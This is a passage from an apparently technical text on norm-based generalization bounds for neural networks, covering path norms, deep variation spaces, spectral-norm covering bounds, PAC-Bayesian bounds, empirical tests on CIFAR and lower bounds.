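where the supremum is over all samples of $m$ points. The first bound of Golowich and colleagues then gives an entropy of order $L\,B_x^2\prod_i\varphi_i^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$. This has the form $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, the second pattern of growth, with $R$ of order $\sqrt{L\ln m}\,B_x\prod_i\varphi_i$.

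So limits on the norms give an exponent of 2 at every depth, and the exponent $2L$ in Theorem 14.17 comes from its layer-by-layer sampling. Converting back with Dudley's integral would only add logarithmic factors, so for test error it is better to use the peeling bound directly.

### Sampling whole paths

A sparse cover can also achieve the exponent 2 directly if it samples the whole network at once. Barron and Klusowski (2018) do this for ReLU networks in *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks*. Giving every unit a copy with the opposite sign makes negative weights positive. Because a positive factor can pass through a ReLU, all the weights can be moved to the input layer, where each path from an input to the output carries the product of the weights along it. These products are non-negative, and dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities.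 Sampling paths with these probabilities gives a sparse network that approximates the original.

With $\ell_1$ limits of this kind, Barron and Klusowski show that the mean squared error of prediction is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3\ln d}m},$$

where $d$ here is the width of each layer as well as the number of inputs. An entropy of order $L^3\ln(d)/\varepsilon^2$ would produce this rate, since it balances $\varepsilon^2$ against the entropy divided by $m$. The width can therefore be far larger than the number of examples.

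Their limits apply to the sum over paths, called the path norm, which can be much smaller than the product of layer norms. Consider the network $y=3\sigma(2x)-4\sigma(x/2)$. The incoming $\ell_1$ norm is 7 at the output and at most 2 in the hidden layer, so the product is 14. The two paths have weights $3\times2=6$ and $4\times\frac12=2$, so the path norm is 8. The path norm still overstates the size of the function, because the two terms partly cancel, leaving $y=4\sigma(x)$.

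### Deep variation spaces

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, define a norm on the function itself, so that such cancellations count. The classes have no limit on width. Start with a class $\mathcal B_1$ of linear functions of the input, plus a constant, with bounded weights. For ReLU networks, each later class consists of all sums

$$\sum_{k=1}^Kv_k\,\sigma(f_k),\qquad f_k\in\mathcal B_{L-1},\quad\sum_k|v_k|\le1,$$

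for any number of terms $K$, together with the limits of such sums. These are nested convex hulls, the same sets that Maurey's lemma approximates. The norm of a function $f$ is the smallest factor $c$ by which one must enlarge $\mathcal B_L$ to include $f$.

This norm is at most the path norm of any network that computes $f$, and the path norm is at most the product of incoming $\ell_1$ norms. In the example above, the norm is at most 4, the path norm is exactly 8 and the product is exactly 14. The norm is also linked to weight decay. If the squares of all the weights and first-layer biases sum to $S$, and the first-layer rows and biases have size at most 1, the norm is at most $(S/L)^{L/2}$, so the network belongs to $\mathcal B_L$ when $S\le L$.

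For activation functions other than the ReLU, steepness needs separate treatment because $\sigma(st)$ can have a different shape for every $s$. Nakhleh and Nowak use the rescaled functions $\sigma(st)/s$, so a steep unit adds to the norm in proportion to its slope. With this rescaling, the same framework also covers sigmoids, GELU and SiLU.

Their proof first bounds the Rademacher complexity with the exponential peeling of Golowich and colleagues and then converts the result into an entropy bound. For the ReLU and for any finite measure over the inputs, the metric entropy of $\mathcal B_L$ in the root-mean-square distance is at most of order

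$$\frac{L+\ln d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Nakhleh and Nowak note that this recovers a bound from later work by Barron and Klusowski. The depth $L$ is now added to $\ln d$, whereas the earlier rate multiplied $\ln d$ by $L^3$. For activation functions with slope at most 1, such as tanh, the $L$ term increases to about $L\ln(L/\varepsilon)$. For GELU and SiLU, whose slopes slightly exceed 1, the bound contains a factor exponential in $L$, though with a base close to 1.

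To compare this with Theorem 14.17, suppose every layer of a ReLU network has an incoming $\ell_1$ norm of at most $V$. Its function norm is then at most $V^L$, and rescaling the accuracy gives an entropy of order

$$\frac{V^{2L}(L+\ln d)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ falls from $2L$ to 2, and the exponent of $V$ from $L(L+1)$ to $2L$. For $L=3$, $V=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 784 inputs, this expression is about $10^9$, while the layer-by-layer recursion with slope 1 gives $3\times10^{22}$. Both figures leave out constants, and the recursion assumes units with bounded outputs. But $10^9$ is still thousands of times the entropy of the trivial cover on 60,000 points. The bound stays large unless $V$ is close to 1, because it multiplies the norms across layers.

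The bound on $\mathcal B_L$ is close to the best possible when there are many inputs. Each ReLU class contains the shallower ones, so the lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$ for two-layer networks also applies to deeper ones. The exponent is 1.99 for 784 inputs but only 1.54 for ten. Closing the gap between the upper and lower bounds is hard because little is known about which functions the deeper classes add. One example is a pyramid-shaped function, which belongs to the three-layer class after suitable scaling but has an infinite two-layer norm when there are at least two inputs.

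Depth adds almost nothing for ReLU networks with one input. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that each of their classes $\mathcal B_L$ fits inside an enlargement of $\mathcal B_2$ that is the same for every $L$. With one input, the two-layer norm is essentially the total change in slope. A zigzag function on $[0,1]$ with $n$ teeth of height 1 changes slope by $4n$ at each of its $2n-1$ inner corners, so its norm is of order $n^2$ at every depth.

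The zigzag networks used to prove Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound lie far outside $\mathcal B_L$, because a norm on the whole function reflects their full amplification.

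## The spectral route: covering whole weight matrices layer by layer

Peeling bounds multiply Frobenius norms across layers, which produced the factor of $10^{10}$ for ten 100-by-100 matrices that preserve length. Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound that multiplies only the spectral norms. It also depends on a second norm of each layer, but adds those contributions across layers. For the same ten matrices, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the whole factor is about 3,200.

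Let $s_i$ be the upper bound on the spectral norm of $A_i$, and $b_i$ the upper bound on its (2,1) norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $A_i$ (the columns of $A_i^\top$). Each row holds the weights entering one unit.

### Covering one layer

Suppose a layer receives the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and write $\|Z\|^2$ for the sum of their squared lengths. Consider all matrices $A$ with at most $w$ rows and columns and a (2,1) norm of at most $b$. In the case needed here, Lemma 3.2 of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the metric entropy of the possible outputs $Az$ by

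$$\left\lceil\frac{\|Z\|^2\,b^2}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2w^2).$$

The proof applies Maurey's lemma from the previous section to the entries of the matrix.

1. Let $E_{ji}$ be the matrix with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ and zeros elsewhere. It copies input $i$ to unit $j$. On the sample, this function has size $n_i$, the root-mean-square value of input $i$.

2. Divide each $E_{ji}$ by $n_i$, so that every such function has size 1. (Inputs that are zero on the whole sample play no role.) The layer is then the sum of the functions $E_{ji}/n_i$ with coefficients $A_{ji}n_i$.

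3. Let $a_j$ be row $j$ of $A$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute coefficients in this row sum to at most $\|a_j\|\,\|Z\|/\sqrt m$. Over all rows, they sum to at most $b\|Z\|/\sqrt m$.

4. The layer therefore lies in the convex hull of at most $2w^2$ functions, each of size $b\|Z\|/\sqrt m$: one for every matrix entry and sign. Maurey's lemma gives the number of draws needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$, and each draw has $2w^2$ possible results.

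For example, take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, input vectors of length 1, $b=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. A hundred draws are enough, and the metric entropy is at most about 1,450, although the layer has a million weights.

### Passing the cover through the network

We assume that every activation function has slope at most 1 and maps zero to zero, as the ReLU does. Bartlett and colleagues build the cover of the network layer by layer, starting from the input.

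1. Cover the possible outputs of the first layer at accuracy $\varepsilon_1$.

2. Take each function in this cover, apply the activation function, and treat the result as a fixed input to the second layer. For each of these inputs, build a new cover at accuracy $\varepsilon_2$.

3. Continue to the last layer. Every choice in one layer leads to its own cover in the next, so the sizes of the covers multiply and their metric entropies add up.

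The cover only has to approximate each layer's outputs on the sample. The older grid proofs covered the weights themselves, so the number of weights appears as a factor in their bounds.

We need to know how large the inputs to each layer can be and how errors grow. Layer $j$ stretches vectors by at most $s_j$, so the inputs to layer $i$ have a total size of at most $\|X\|\,s_1\cdots s_{i-1}$, where $\|X\|^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the network's inputs. If the approximation is off by $e_{i-1}$ after layer $i-1$, layer $i$ stretches this error to at most $s_ie_{i-1}$ and adds a new error of $\varepsilon_i$. The error at the output is therefore at most

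$$\sum_{i=1}^L\varepsilon_i\,s_{i+1}\cdots s_L.$$

### Dividing the error among the layers

Let $t_i=\varepsilon_i\,s_{i+1}\cdots s_L$ be the part of the final error that comes from layer $i$. These parts must sum to $\varepsilon$. Leaving out rounding, the one-layer lemma gives a total entropy of

$$\ln(2w^2)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{b_i^2\,\|X\|^2\,s_1^2\cdots s_{i-1}^2}{m\,\varepsilon_i^2}
=\frac{\|X\|^2\ln(2w^2)}{m}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j^2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{(b_i/s_i)^2}{t_i^2}.$$

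Only the last sum depends on how we divide the error. To minimise it, write $r_i=b_i/s_i$ and use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint $\sum_it_i=\varepsilon$. Setting the derivative with respect to $t_i$ to zero gives $2r_i^2/t_i^3=\lambda$, so $t_i$ must be proportional to $r_i^{2/3}$:

$$t_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{r_i^{2/3}}{\sum_jr_j^{2/3}}.$$

The sum is convex in the $t_i$, so this is its minimum. Substituting gives

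$$\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{t_i^2}=\frac{\big(\sum_jr_j^{2/3}\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_ir_i^{2-4/3}=\frac{\big(\sum_ir_i^{2/3}\big)^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is where the unusual powers in the final result, Theorem 3.3, come from:

$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le\frac{\|X\|^2\ln(2w^2)}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

Bartlett and colleagues do not average the squared distance over the examples, so their version has no $m$. With two layers and ratios of 8 and 1, the best division gives the first layer four fifths of the error, and the last factor is $(4+1)^3=125$. Dividing the error equally would give $2^2(8^2+1^2)=260$.

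*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) points out a small gap in the published proof. The approximating matrices from Maurey's lemma need not satisfy the limits on the (2,1) and spectral norms, and the bound on the size of each layer's inputs relies on the spectral limit. Replacing them with nearby matrices that satisfy both limits closes the gap but doubles the error, which makes the metric entropy bound four times as large. The proof also omits the rounding up in the one-layer lemma. Neither correction changes how the bound grows when the norms are large.

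### The margin bound

The entropy has the form $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, the second of the three patterns in the first section, at every depth. The norm-based cover of Anthony and Bartlett had the exponent $2L$ in place of 2. Call

$$S=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

the spectral complexity of the network. A cover of the ramp losses at accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires a cover of the networks at accuracy $\gamma\varepsilon/2$. Together with the correction by Graf and colleagues, this gives

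$$R=\frac{4S}{\gamma}\,\frac{\|X\|}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt{\ln(2w^2)}.$$

Dudley's integral with $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$ then yields, again leaving out rounding,

$$\Pr[f\text{ errs}]\le\widehat R_\gamma(f)+\frac{8+12R\ln m}{\sqrt m}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The union bound over norm limits described in the first section lets us use the trained network's own norms for $s_i$ and $b_i$.

The number of classes $k$ doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, because the cover approximates the whole output vector at once. Earlier analyses treated each output separately, so their bounds had an extra factor of $\sqrt k$.

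The constants are still large. With the best choice of $\alpha$, twice the Rademacher bound falls below 1 only when $m$ exceeds about $12{,}200R^2$. For the 88,500-weight ReLU network from the previous sections, with two classes and one output, the 4 in $R$ becomes a 2. If every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, the product of the spectral norms times $\|X\|/\sqrt m$ is at least $\gamma$, because the network cannot stretch its inputs by more than the product of those norms. The ratio $b_i/s_i$ is never below 1, so $R^2$ is at least $4L^3\ln(2w^2)\approx1{,}500$. Whatever the weights are, $m$ must then exceed 18 million, about 300 times the 60,000 images in the standard training set.

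### Width and the (2,1) norm

The width appears in the formula only inside the logarithm. If we instead limited the Frobenius norm to $\varphi$, the width would also appear as a factor outside the logarithm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lengths of $w$ rows sum to at most $\sqrt w$ times the Frobenius norm, so $b^2$ in the one-layer lemma would become $w\varphi^2$.

This extra factor is necessary. Suppose the sample consists of the $w$ standard unit vectors, one for each input coordinate. The layer's outputs are then the columns of $A$, so covering the outputs means covering a ball in $w^2$ dimensions. Comparing volumes shows that this takes at least $2^{w^2}$ balls of half the radius. For $w=1{,}000$, the metric entropy is therefore at least 693,000, while the lemma's formula with $\varphi^2$ in place of $b^2$ would give only 58,000.

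The (2,1) norm is closer to the Frobenius norm when a few units carry most of the weight. If only ten of 1,000 rows are nonzero and all ten have the same length, the (2,1) norm is $\sqrt{10}$ times the Frobenius norm, compared with $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ times when all 1,000 rows have equal length.

In many networks, however, the (2,1) norm itself grows with the width. The ratio $b_i/s_i$ ranges from 1, for a layer with a single active unit, to $w$, for a layer that preserves lengths. For $L$ length-preserving layers, the last factor in the entropy is $L^3w^2$, which is larger than the number of weights. For the 88,500-weight network, the bound requires 59 billion examples, compared with 37 billion from counting sign patterns, when the first two layers have perpendicular rows of length 1, the output row has length 1, and inputs and margins are of size 1.

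The same problem affects Transformers. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, observe that (2,1) norms can stay small for sparse matrices but typically grow with the width of the model. An earlier Transformer bound based on these norms also contains a factor $C^L$, where $C$ depends on the layers' spectral norms. This factor is harmless if $C\le1$, but if $C>1$ it quickly makes the bound loose for deep models.

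### Reference matrices

We can also let $b_i$ bound the (2,1) norm of $A_i-M_i$ instead of $A_i$, where $M_i$ is a fixed matrix. The proof hardly changes, because for a fixed input $z$, the output $A_iz$ is the sum of the fixed vector $M_iz$ and $(A_i-M_i)z$. Shifting a cover of the possible values of $(A_i-M_i)z$ by $M_iz$ gives a cover of the possible outputs with the same number of elements. The spectral norm bounds still apply to $A_i$ itself, because $A_i$ determines how much the layer stretches errors.

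One must choose the reference matrices before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero matrices for a standard network and identity matrices for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Suppose a layer of width 1,000 starts as the identity, and training changes ten of its rows by 0.1 each in Euclidean norm. The layer's (2,1) norm is about 1,000, but its distance from the identity in the same norm is only 1.

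Another natural choice is the network's random initial weights. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) note in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that the bound then improves if the weights stay close to their starting values, especially if training changes only a few of them. They still describe such bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins".

### The PAC-Bayesian version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound without covering numbers. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights. They depend on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of these weights is from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. To prove their bound, Neyshabur et al. found the largest random perturbation that the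 network can tolerate.

1. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, a random perturbation of the weights moves no output by $\gamma/4$ or more on any input. Then, with high probability, the unperturbed network's error rate exceeds the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$ by no more than a term of order $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(m/\delta))/m}$.

2. If the perturbation $U_i$ of layer $i$ has a spectral norm of at most $s_i/L$, the output moves by at most
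$$e\,B_x\Big(\prod_is_i\Big)\sum_i\frac{\|U_i\|}{s_i},$$
where $B_x$ limits the length of the inputs, $\|U_i\|$ is the spectral norm and $s_i$ is now the actual spectral norm of $A_i$. Each layer can enlarge earlier errors by a further factor of $1+1/L$, and $(1+1/L)^L$ is less than $e$.

3. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to every weight. With probability at least 1/2, the spectral norm of the noise is at most $\tau\sqrt{2w\ln(4Lw)}$ in every layer.

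4. Take Gaussian noise around zero with the same $\tau$ as the prior. The KL divergence is then $\sum_i\varphi_i^2/(2\tau^2)$, where $\varphi_i$ is the Frobenius norm of $A_i$. A larger $\tau$ lowers it, so use the largest value that step 1 allows.

Because a positive factor can move from one layer of a ReLU network to another, one can assume that all the spectral norms are equal. The gap is then of order

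$$\frac{B_x}{\gamma\sqrt m}\,\Big(\prod_is_i\Big)\,L\sqrt{w}\,\Big(\sum_i\frac{\varphi_i^2}{s_i^2}\Big)^{1/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The factor $\sqrt w$ comes from step 3, since the spectral norm of a noise matrix grows like the square root of its width.

Two inequalities show that this bound never improves on the one from covering numbers, apart from logarithms and constants. For each layer,

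$$b_i\le\sqrt w\,\varphi_i,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used above. For any non-negative numbers $r_1,\dots,r_L$,

$$\Big(\sum_ir_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\le L\Big(\sum_ir_i^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

because the cube root is concave, so the average of the cube roots of the $r_i^2$ is at most the cube root of their average. With $r_i=b_i/s_i$, the two inequalities turn the spectral complexity into the PAC-Bayesian factor. They are both equalities if all rows within a layer have the same length and the ratio $b_i/s_i$ is the same in every layer.

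The order of publication explains why both bounds exist. The first version of the covering bound used the sum of all absolute weights in a layer instead of the (2,1) norm. For dense weights of similar size, that sum is $w\varphi_i$, and the PAC-Bayesian bound was better by a factor of about $\sqrt w$. After Bartlett and colleagues replaced the sum with the (2,1) norm, Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged that the new covering bound was always better than their PAC-Bayesian one. The PAC-Bayesian proof is still shorter and doesn't need Maurey's lemma.

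Neyshabur and colleagues also asked when their bound could improve on the VC-dimension, which is of order $L^2w^2$ up to logarithms. Even if the product of spectral norms, input size and inverse margin is 1, an improvement requires the ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm in each layer to be well below $\sqrt{w/L}$. This ratio never exceeds $\sqrt w$, so a moderately low rank or many similar units would be enough. They expect no improvement for unstructured random matrices.

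### The AlexNet experiments

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether their spectral complexity tracks the difficulty of a task. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier from 2012, on both true and random labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The main datasets were CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

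For CIFAR-10, they plotted the excess risk (test error minus training error) and the product of the spectral norms after each pass through the data. Both were larger for random labels, and their curves had similar shapes. But the product of norms kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth, because the margins increased along with the weights.

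Other plots showed the distribution of margins over the training examples. The raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues then divided each margin by $S\|X\|/m$, the main factor in their bound, so that larger normalised margins correspond to a smaller bound. The distribution for random labels now lay clearly below the one for true labels. MNIST had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10 when both had true labels, but slightly smaller ones when both had random labels. CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of images into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference.

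These results answer part of the objection from random labels, because networks trained on random labels have larger spectral complexity than those trained on true ones. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports a similar result for another convolutional network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Several norm-based measures, including a spectral one, were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set.

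The plots do not show how large the bound is, however, because Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the curves of spectral norms to meet the curves of excess risk and left logarithms out of the normalised margins. They also computed the figures with the sum of absolute weights from their first version, though they report negligible differences with the (2,1) norm. Most importantly, they varied the data and the labels but kept the architecture and training method the same.

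Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, did the reverse. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, using three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss and ranked the networks by the gap between training and test error. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and $-1$ for opposite ones, to compare this ranking with those from more than 40 measures.

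A measure based on the spectral bound had a correlation of $-0.54$ with the gap, so networks with higher spectral complexity tended to have smaller gaps. Varying one setting at a time gave a negative average correlation for all seven settings, from $-0.07$ for weight decay to $-0.91$ for depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, but each extra layer multiplied the bound by another spectral norm. Using the initial weights as reference matrices lowered the overall correlation to $-0.58$. With the reference matrices set to zero, the measure had a correlation of $-0.62$ on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

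This contradicts the claim in *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019) that spectral complexity generally correlates with test error. It is consistent with the AlexNet plots, since a measure can be larger for harder tasks and still rank networks wrongly on a single task. Jiang and colleagues also warn that random labels change the dataset artificially, so a measure that works on them may not work in ordinary training. Their experiment is the more relevant test for choosing between architectures or training settings, and the spectral complexity fails it.

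### Convolutional and residual networks

The spectral bound is far too large when applied directly to a convolutional layer, because the layer's full matrix contains a copy of each filter for every position in the image. For 32 by 32 pixel images and 3 by 3 filters, the matrix's (2,1) norm is at least 341 times the corresponding norm of the filters. Graf and colleagues define this filter norm as the sum, over all output channels and filter positions, of the Euclidean length of the weights across the input channels.

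Their proof again uses Maurey's lemma, but each draw now picks a single filter weight, which acts at every position of the image at once. With $P_i$ filter weights in layer $i$, a draw has $2P_i$ possible results. Let $n=\lceil\|Z\|^2b^2/(m\varepsilon^2)\rceil$ be the number of draws, where $b$ limits the filter norm. There are at most $(2P_i)^n$ sequences of draws. Since their order doesn't affect the average, one can also record only how often each result occurs, which is a number between 0 and $n$. This gives at most $(n+1)^{2P_i}$ possibilities, so the metric entropy of the layer is at most

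$$\min\big\{\,n\ln(2P_i),\;\;2P_i\ln(n+1)\,\big\}.$$

Counting the cover's elements the first way gives a norm-based bound, like that of Bartlett and colleagues, and the second way gives a parameter-counting bound.

Residual networks also require a rule for addition. A residual block computes $g(x)+h(x)$, where $g$ is a fixed shortcut, often the identity, and $h$ consists of several layers. Adding a cover of one class to a cover of another gives a cover of the sums. Its accuracy is the sum of the two accuracies, and its size is at most the product of the two sizes. The shortcut is fixed, so it needs no cover, but it affects how far the block can stretch differences. If $g$ is the identity and the layers in $h$ have limits $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the block's limit is $1+s_1\cdots s_n$.

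Graf and colleagues evaluated these and several older bounds on convolutional networks with 6 and 11 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The bounds that depend mainly on the number of parameters were the smallest, but all the bounds were vacuous.

### Excess capacity

Graf and colleagues then asked how far they could tighten the norm limits before a network performs worse on new data. They call the unneeded part of the bound excess capacity. They trained ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After every 15 training steps, they moved the weights back within limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and on its distance from the initial weights. For each dataset, they report the tightest limits that kept the test error no higher than with unrestricted training.

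| Dataset and training | Median Lipschitz constant | Median distance | Training error | Test error | Norm-based bound | Parameter-counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unrestricted | 1.63 | 60.3 | 0% | 24% | $1.0\times10^{10}$ | 880 |
| CIFAR-10, restricted | 0.80 | 50.0 | 6% | 21% | $1.8\times10^{8}$ | 780 |
| CIFAR-100, unrestricted | 2.17 | 129.1 | 0% | 54% | $1.7\times10^{11}$ | 930 |
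| CIFAR-100, restricted | 0.80 | 70.0 | 36% | 52% | $2.6\times10^{8}$ | 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet, unrestricted | 3.05 | 287.3 | 0% | 62% | $4.5\times10^{13}$ | 1,100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, restricted | 0.80 | 130.0 | 41% | 62% | $8.9\times10^{8}$ | 890 |

The last two columns are upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, which never exceeds 1/2. For Tiny ImageNet, the limits reduced the norm-based bound by a factor of about 50,000 without raising the test error. The bounds for the easiest and hardest datasets differed by a factor of 4,500 under unrestricted training, but only by a factor of 5 with the limits. Most of the extra weight growth on harder tasks was therefore not needed to perform well on new data. The parameter-counting bound fell by only 11 to 19 percent because it depends only logarithmically on the norms.

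Graf and colleagues conclude that the norm-based measure explains the networks' behaviour better, although it gives a far larger bound. The restricted networks have smaller gaps between training and test error, which is consistent with that measure. But the gap shrank mainly because the training error rose. On Tiny ImageNet, it went from 0 to 41 percent while the test error stayed at 62 percent. The networks also had no batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside a network during training, and leaving it out noticeably raised the test error. These networks can reach the same test error with much smaller norms, but even the smallest norm-based bound in the table is more than 300 million times the largest possible Rademacher complexity.

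## Lower bounds: which weight norms can replace a parameter count

All the norm-based bounds so far are much too large for trained networks. Sharper proofs might shrink them, but not below the lower bounds. To prove a lower bound, it is enough to find networks that satisfy the norm limits and still produce many different patterns on a sample. The main question is which norm limits keep the complexity finite as the width grows, because only those can replace a parameter count.

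### The product of spectral norms

Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound, their Theorem 3.4, for ReLU networks with one output and a width of at least 2 in every other layer. The only limit is that the product of the spectral norms is at most $r$. These networks include every linear function $x\mapsto a\cdot x$ with $\|a\|\le r/2$:

1. Two units in the first layer compute $a\cdot x$ and $-a\cdot x$, which the ReLU turns into $\sigma(a\cdot x)$ and $\sigma(-a\cdot x)$.

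2. The middle layers copy both values. Neither is negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first, which gives $a\cdot x$.

The spectral norms are $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ for the first layer, $\sqrt2$ for the last and 1 for the others, so their product is $2\|a\|$. The class is therefore at least as complex as this set of linear functions. By the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, a sum of the inputs with random signs has an expected length of at least $\|X\|/\sqrt2$, so

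$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\ge\frac{r\,\|X\|}{2\sqrt2\,m}.$$

The published theorem lacks the factor $1/m$, which appears in the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity but is dropped in the proof. The printed lower bound cannot be right, because it can exceed the largest possible output, $rB_x$, and the complexity cannot. If all inputs have length $B_x$, then $\|X\|=B_x\sqrt m$, so the printed bound grows with the sample size. The corrected bound falls like $1/\sqrt m$.

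The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues also contains the product of spectral norms and $\|X\|/m$. The lower bound doesn't match its remaining factors, which are $\ln m$, $\sqrt{\ln(2w^2)}$ and

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

This last factor is at least $L^{3/2}$, and it is about 290 for the 88,500-weight ReLU network with perpendicular rows of length 1. The networks in the proof have only two units per layer, so their (2,1) norms are small, with $b_i/s_i$ at most 2. Limiting the (2,1) norms as well would therefore not remove the product of spectral norms from the bound. But networks this narrow don't show the effect of width.

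### Why the norm of the product is not enough

The spectral norm of the product $A_L\cdots A_1$ is never larger than the product of the spectral norms, and it can be much smaller. In a network without activation functions, it would be the right quantity, because the network just multiplies its input by this one matrix. A two-layer ReLU network shows that it fails in general. Let

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

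Then $A_2A_1=1-1=0$, but the network computes

$$A_2\,\sigma(A_1x)=\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=|x|.$$

The product has norm 0, while the product of the norms is $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=2$. Bartlett and colleagues mention that such networks exist, as a check on their lower bound.

Kabra and Branson (2017), in *Network-Size Independent Covering Number Bounds for Deep Networks*, a short preprint, nevertheless propose a bound that uses the norm of the product. Their networks apply several hidden layers and then a final weight vector $v$ of length at most $a$. They first state that

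$$\ln N_\infty(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le\frac{36\,a^2B_x^2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\Big(\frac{8aB_xrm}\varepsilon+4m+1\Big),$$

where $r$ is the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms. They then replace $r$ with $r'$, the spectral norm of the product of the hidden matrices.

The second version, the bound with $r'$, is false. A counterexample uses $A_1$ and $A_2$ above as two hidden layers, with $x$ and $v$ in $[-1,1]$. The second ReLU leaves $|x|$ unchanged, so the networks compute $v|x|$. Since $r'=0$, the bound on the metric entropy is 0, which would mean that a single function covers the class at every accuracy. But if the sample contains $x=1$, the outputs at that point fill $[-1,1]$, and a cover at accuracy 0.1 needs ten functions.

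The error is the preprint's claim that applying a ReLU to a layer's outputs always gives vectors the layer could already produce. The outputs of $A_1$ are the vectors $(x,-x)$, but the ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, which is not one of them.

The first version, with $r$, is correct if the hidden matrices are fixed. The network is then a linear function of fixed features of length at most $rB_x$, and the inequality is a known theorem about linear functions. Kabra and Branson also absorb each layer's rotation into the weights above it, which would extend the bound to hidden matrices that vary, but this step fails when a ReLU lies between them. If it worked, spectral limits alone would give a bound that doesn't depend on the width.

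### Spectral limits and width

Golowich and colleagues show that spectral limits cannot give such a bound. Their example has $w$ inputs and a diagonal first layer with entries $a_1,\dots,a_w$. The first activation function takes the largest entry of the layer's output, so only one number remains, and the later layers multiply it by $s_2\cdots s_L$. Each training input is $B_x$ times one of the $w$ standard unit vectors, and each of these vectors occurs equally often. On the $k$-th vector the network outputs

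$$s_2\cdots s_L\,B_x\max(0,a_k).$$

The network can therefore choose its output separately for each of the $w$ groups of identical inputs. A group has $m/w$ examples, so its random signs add up to something of order $\sqrt{m/w}$. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which means that every entry can equal $s_1$ at the same time. Setting $a_k=s_1$ where the signs have a positive sum, and $a_k=0$ elsewhere, gives an average of about $0.4\sqrt{m/w}$ per group. Over $w$ groups, the result is

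$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\gtrsim0.4\,B_x\Big(\prod_is_i\Big)\sqrt{\frac wm}.$$

If the Frobenius norm is at most $\varphi_1$, $w$ equal entries can be at most $\varphi_1/\sqrt w$ each, and the width cancels. Golowich and colleagues prove the lower bound for all Schatten norms. The Schatten $p$-norm is the $p$-norm of a matrix's singular values, so $p=2$ gives the Frobenius norm and $p=\infty$ gives the spectral norm. For $p>2$, the lower bound contains the factor $w^{1/2-1/p}$, so limiting a Schatten norm weaker than the Frobenius norm does not remove the width.

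Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, object that a high Rademacher complexity doesn't always mean that learning requires many examples. Rademacher complexity grows with the size of the outputs, which has only a limited effect on a bounded loss such as the ramp loss. For example, linear functions of $d$ inputs can have arbitrarily high Rademacher complexity if their weights are large enough, but they never shatter more than about $d$ points.

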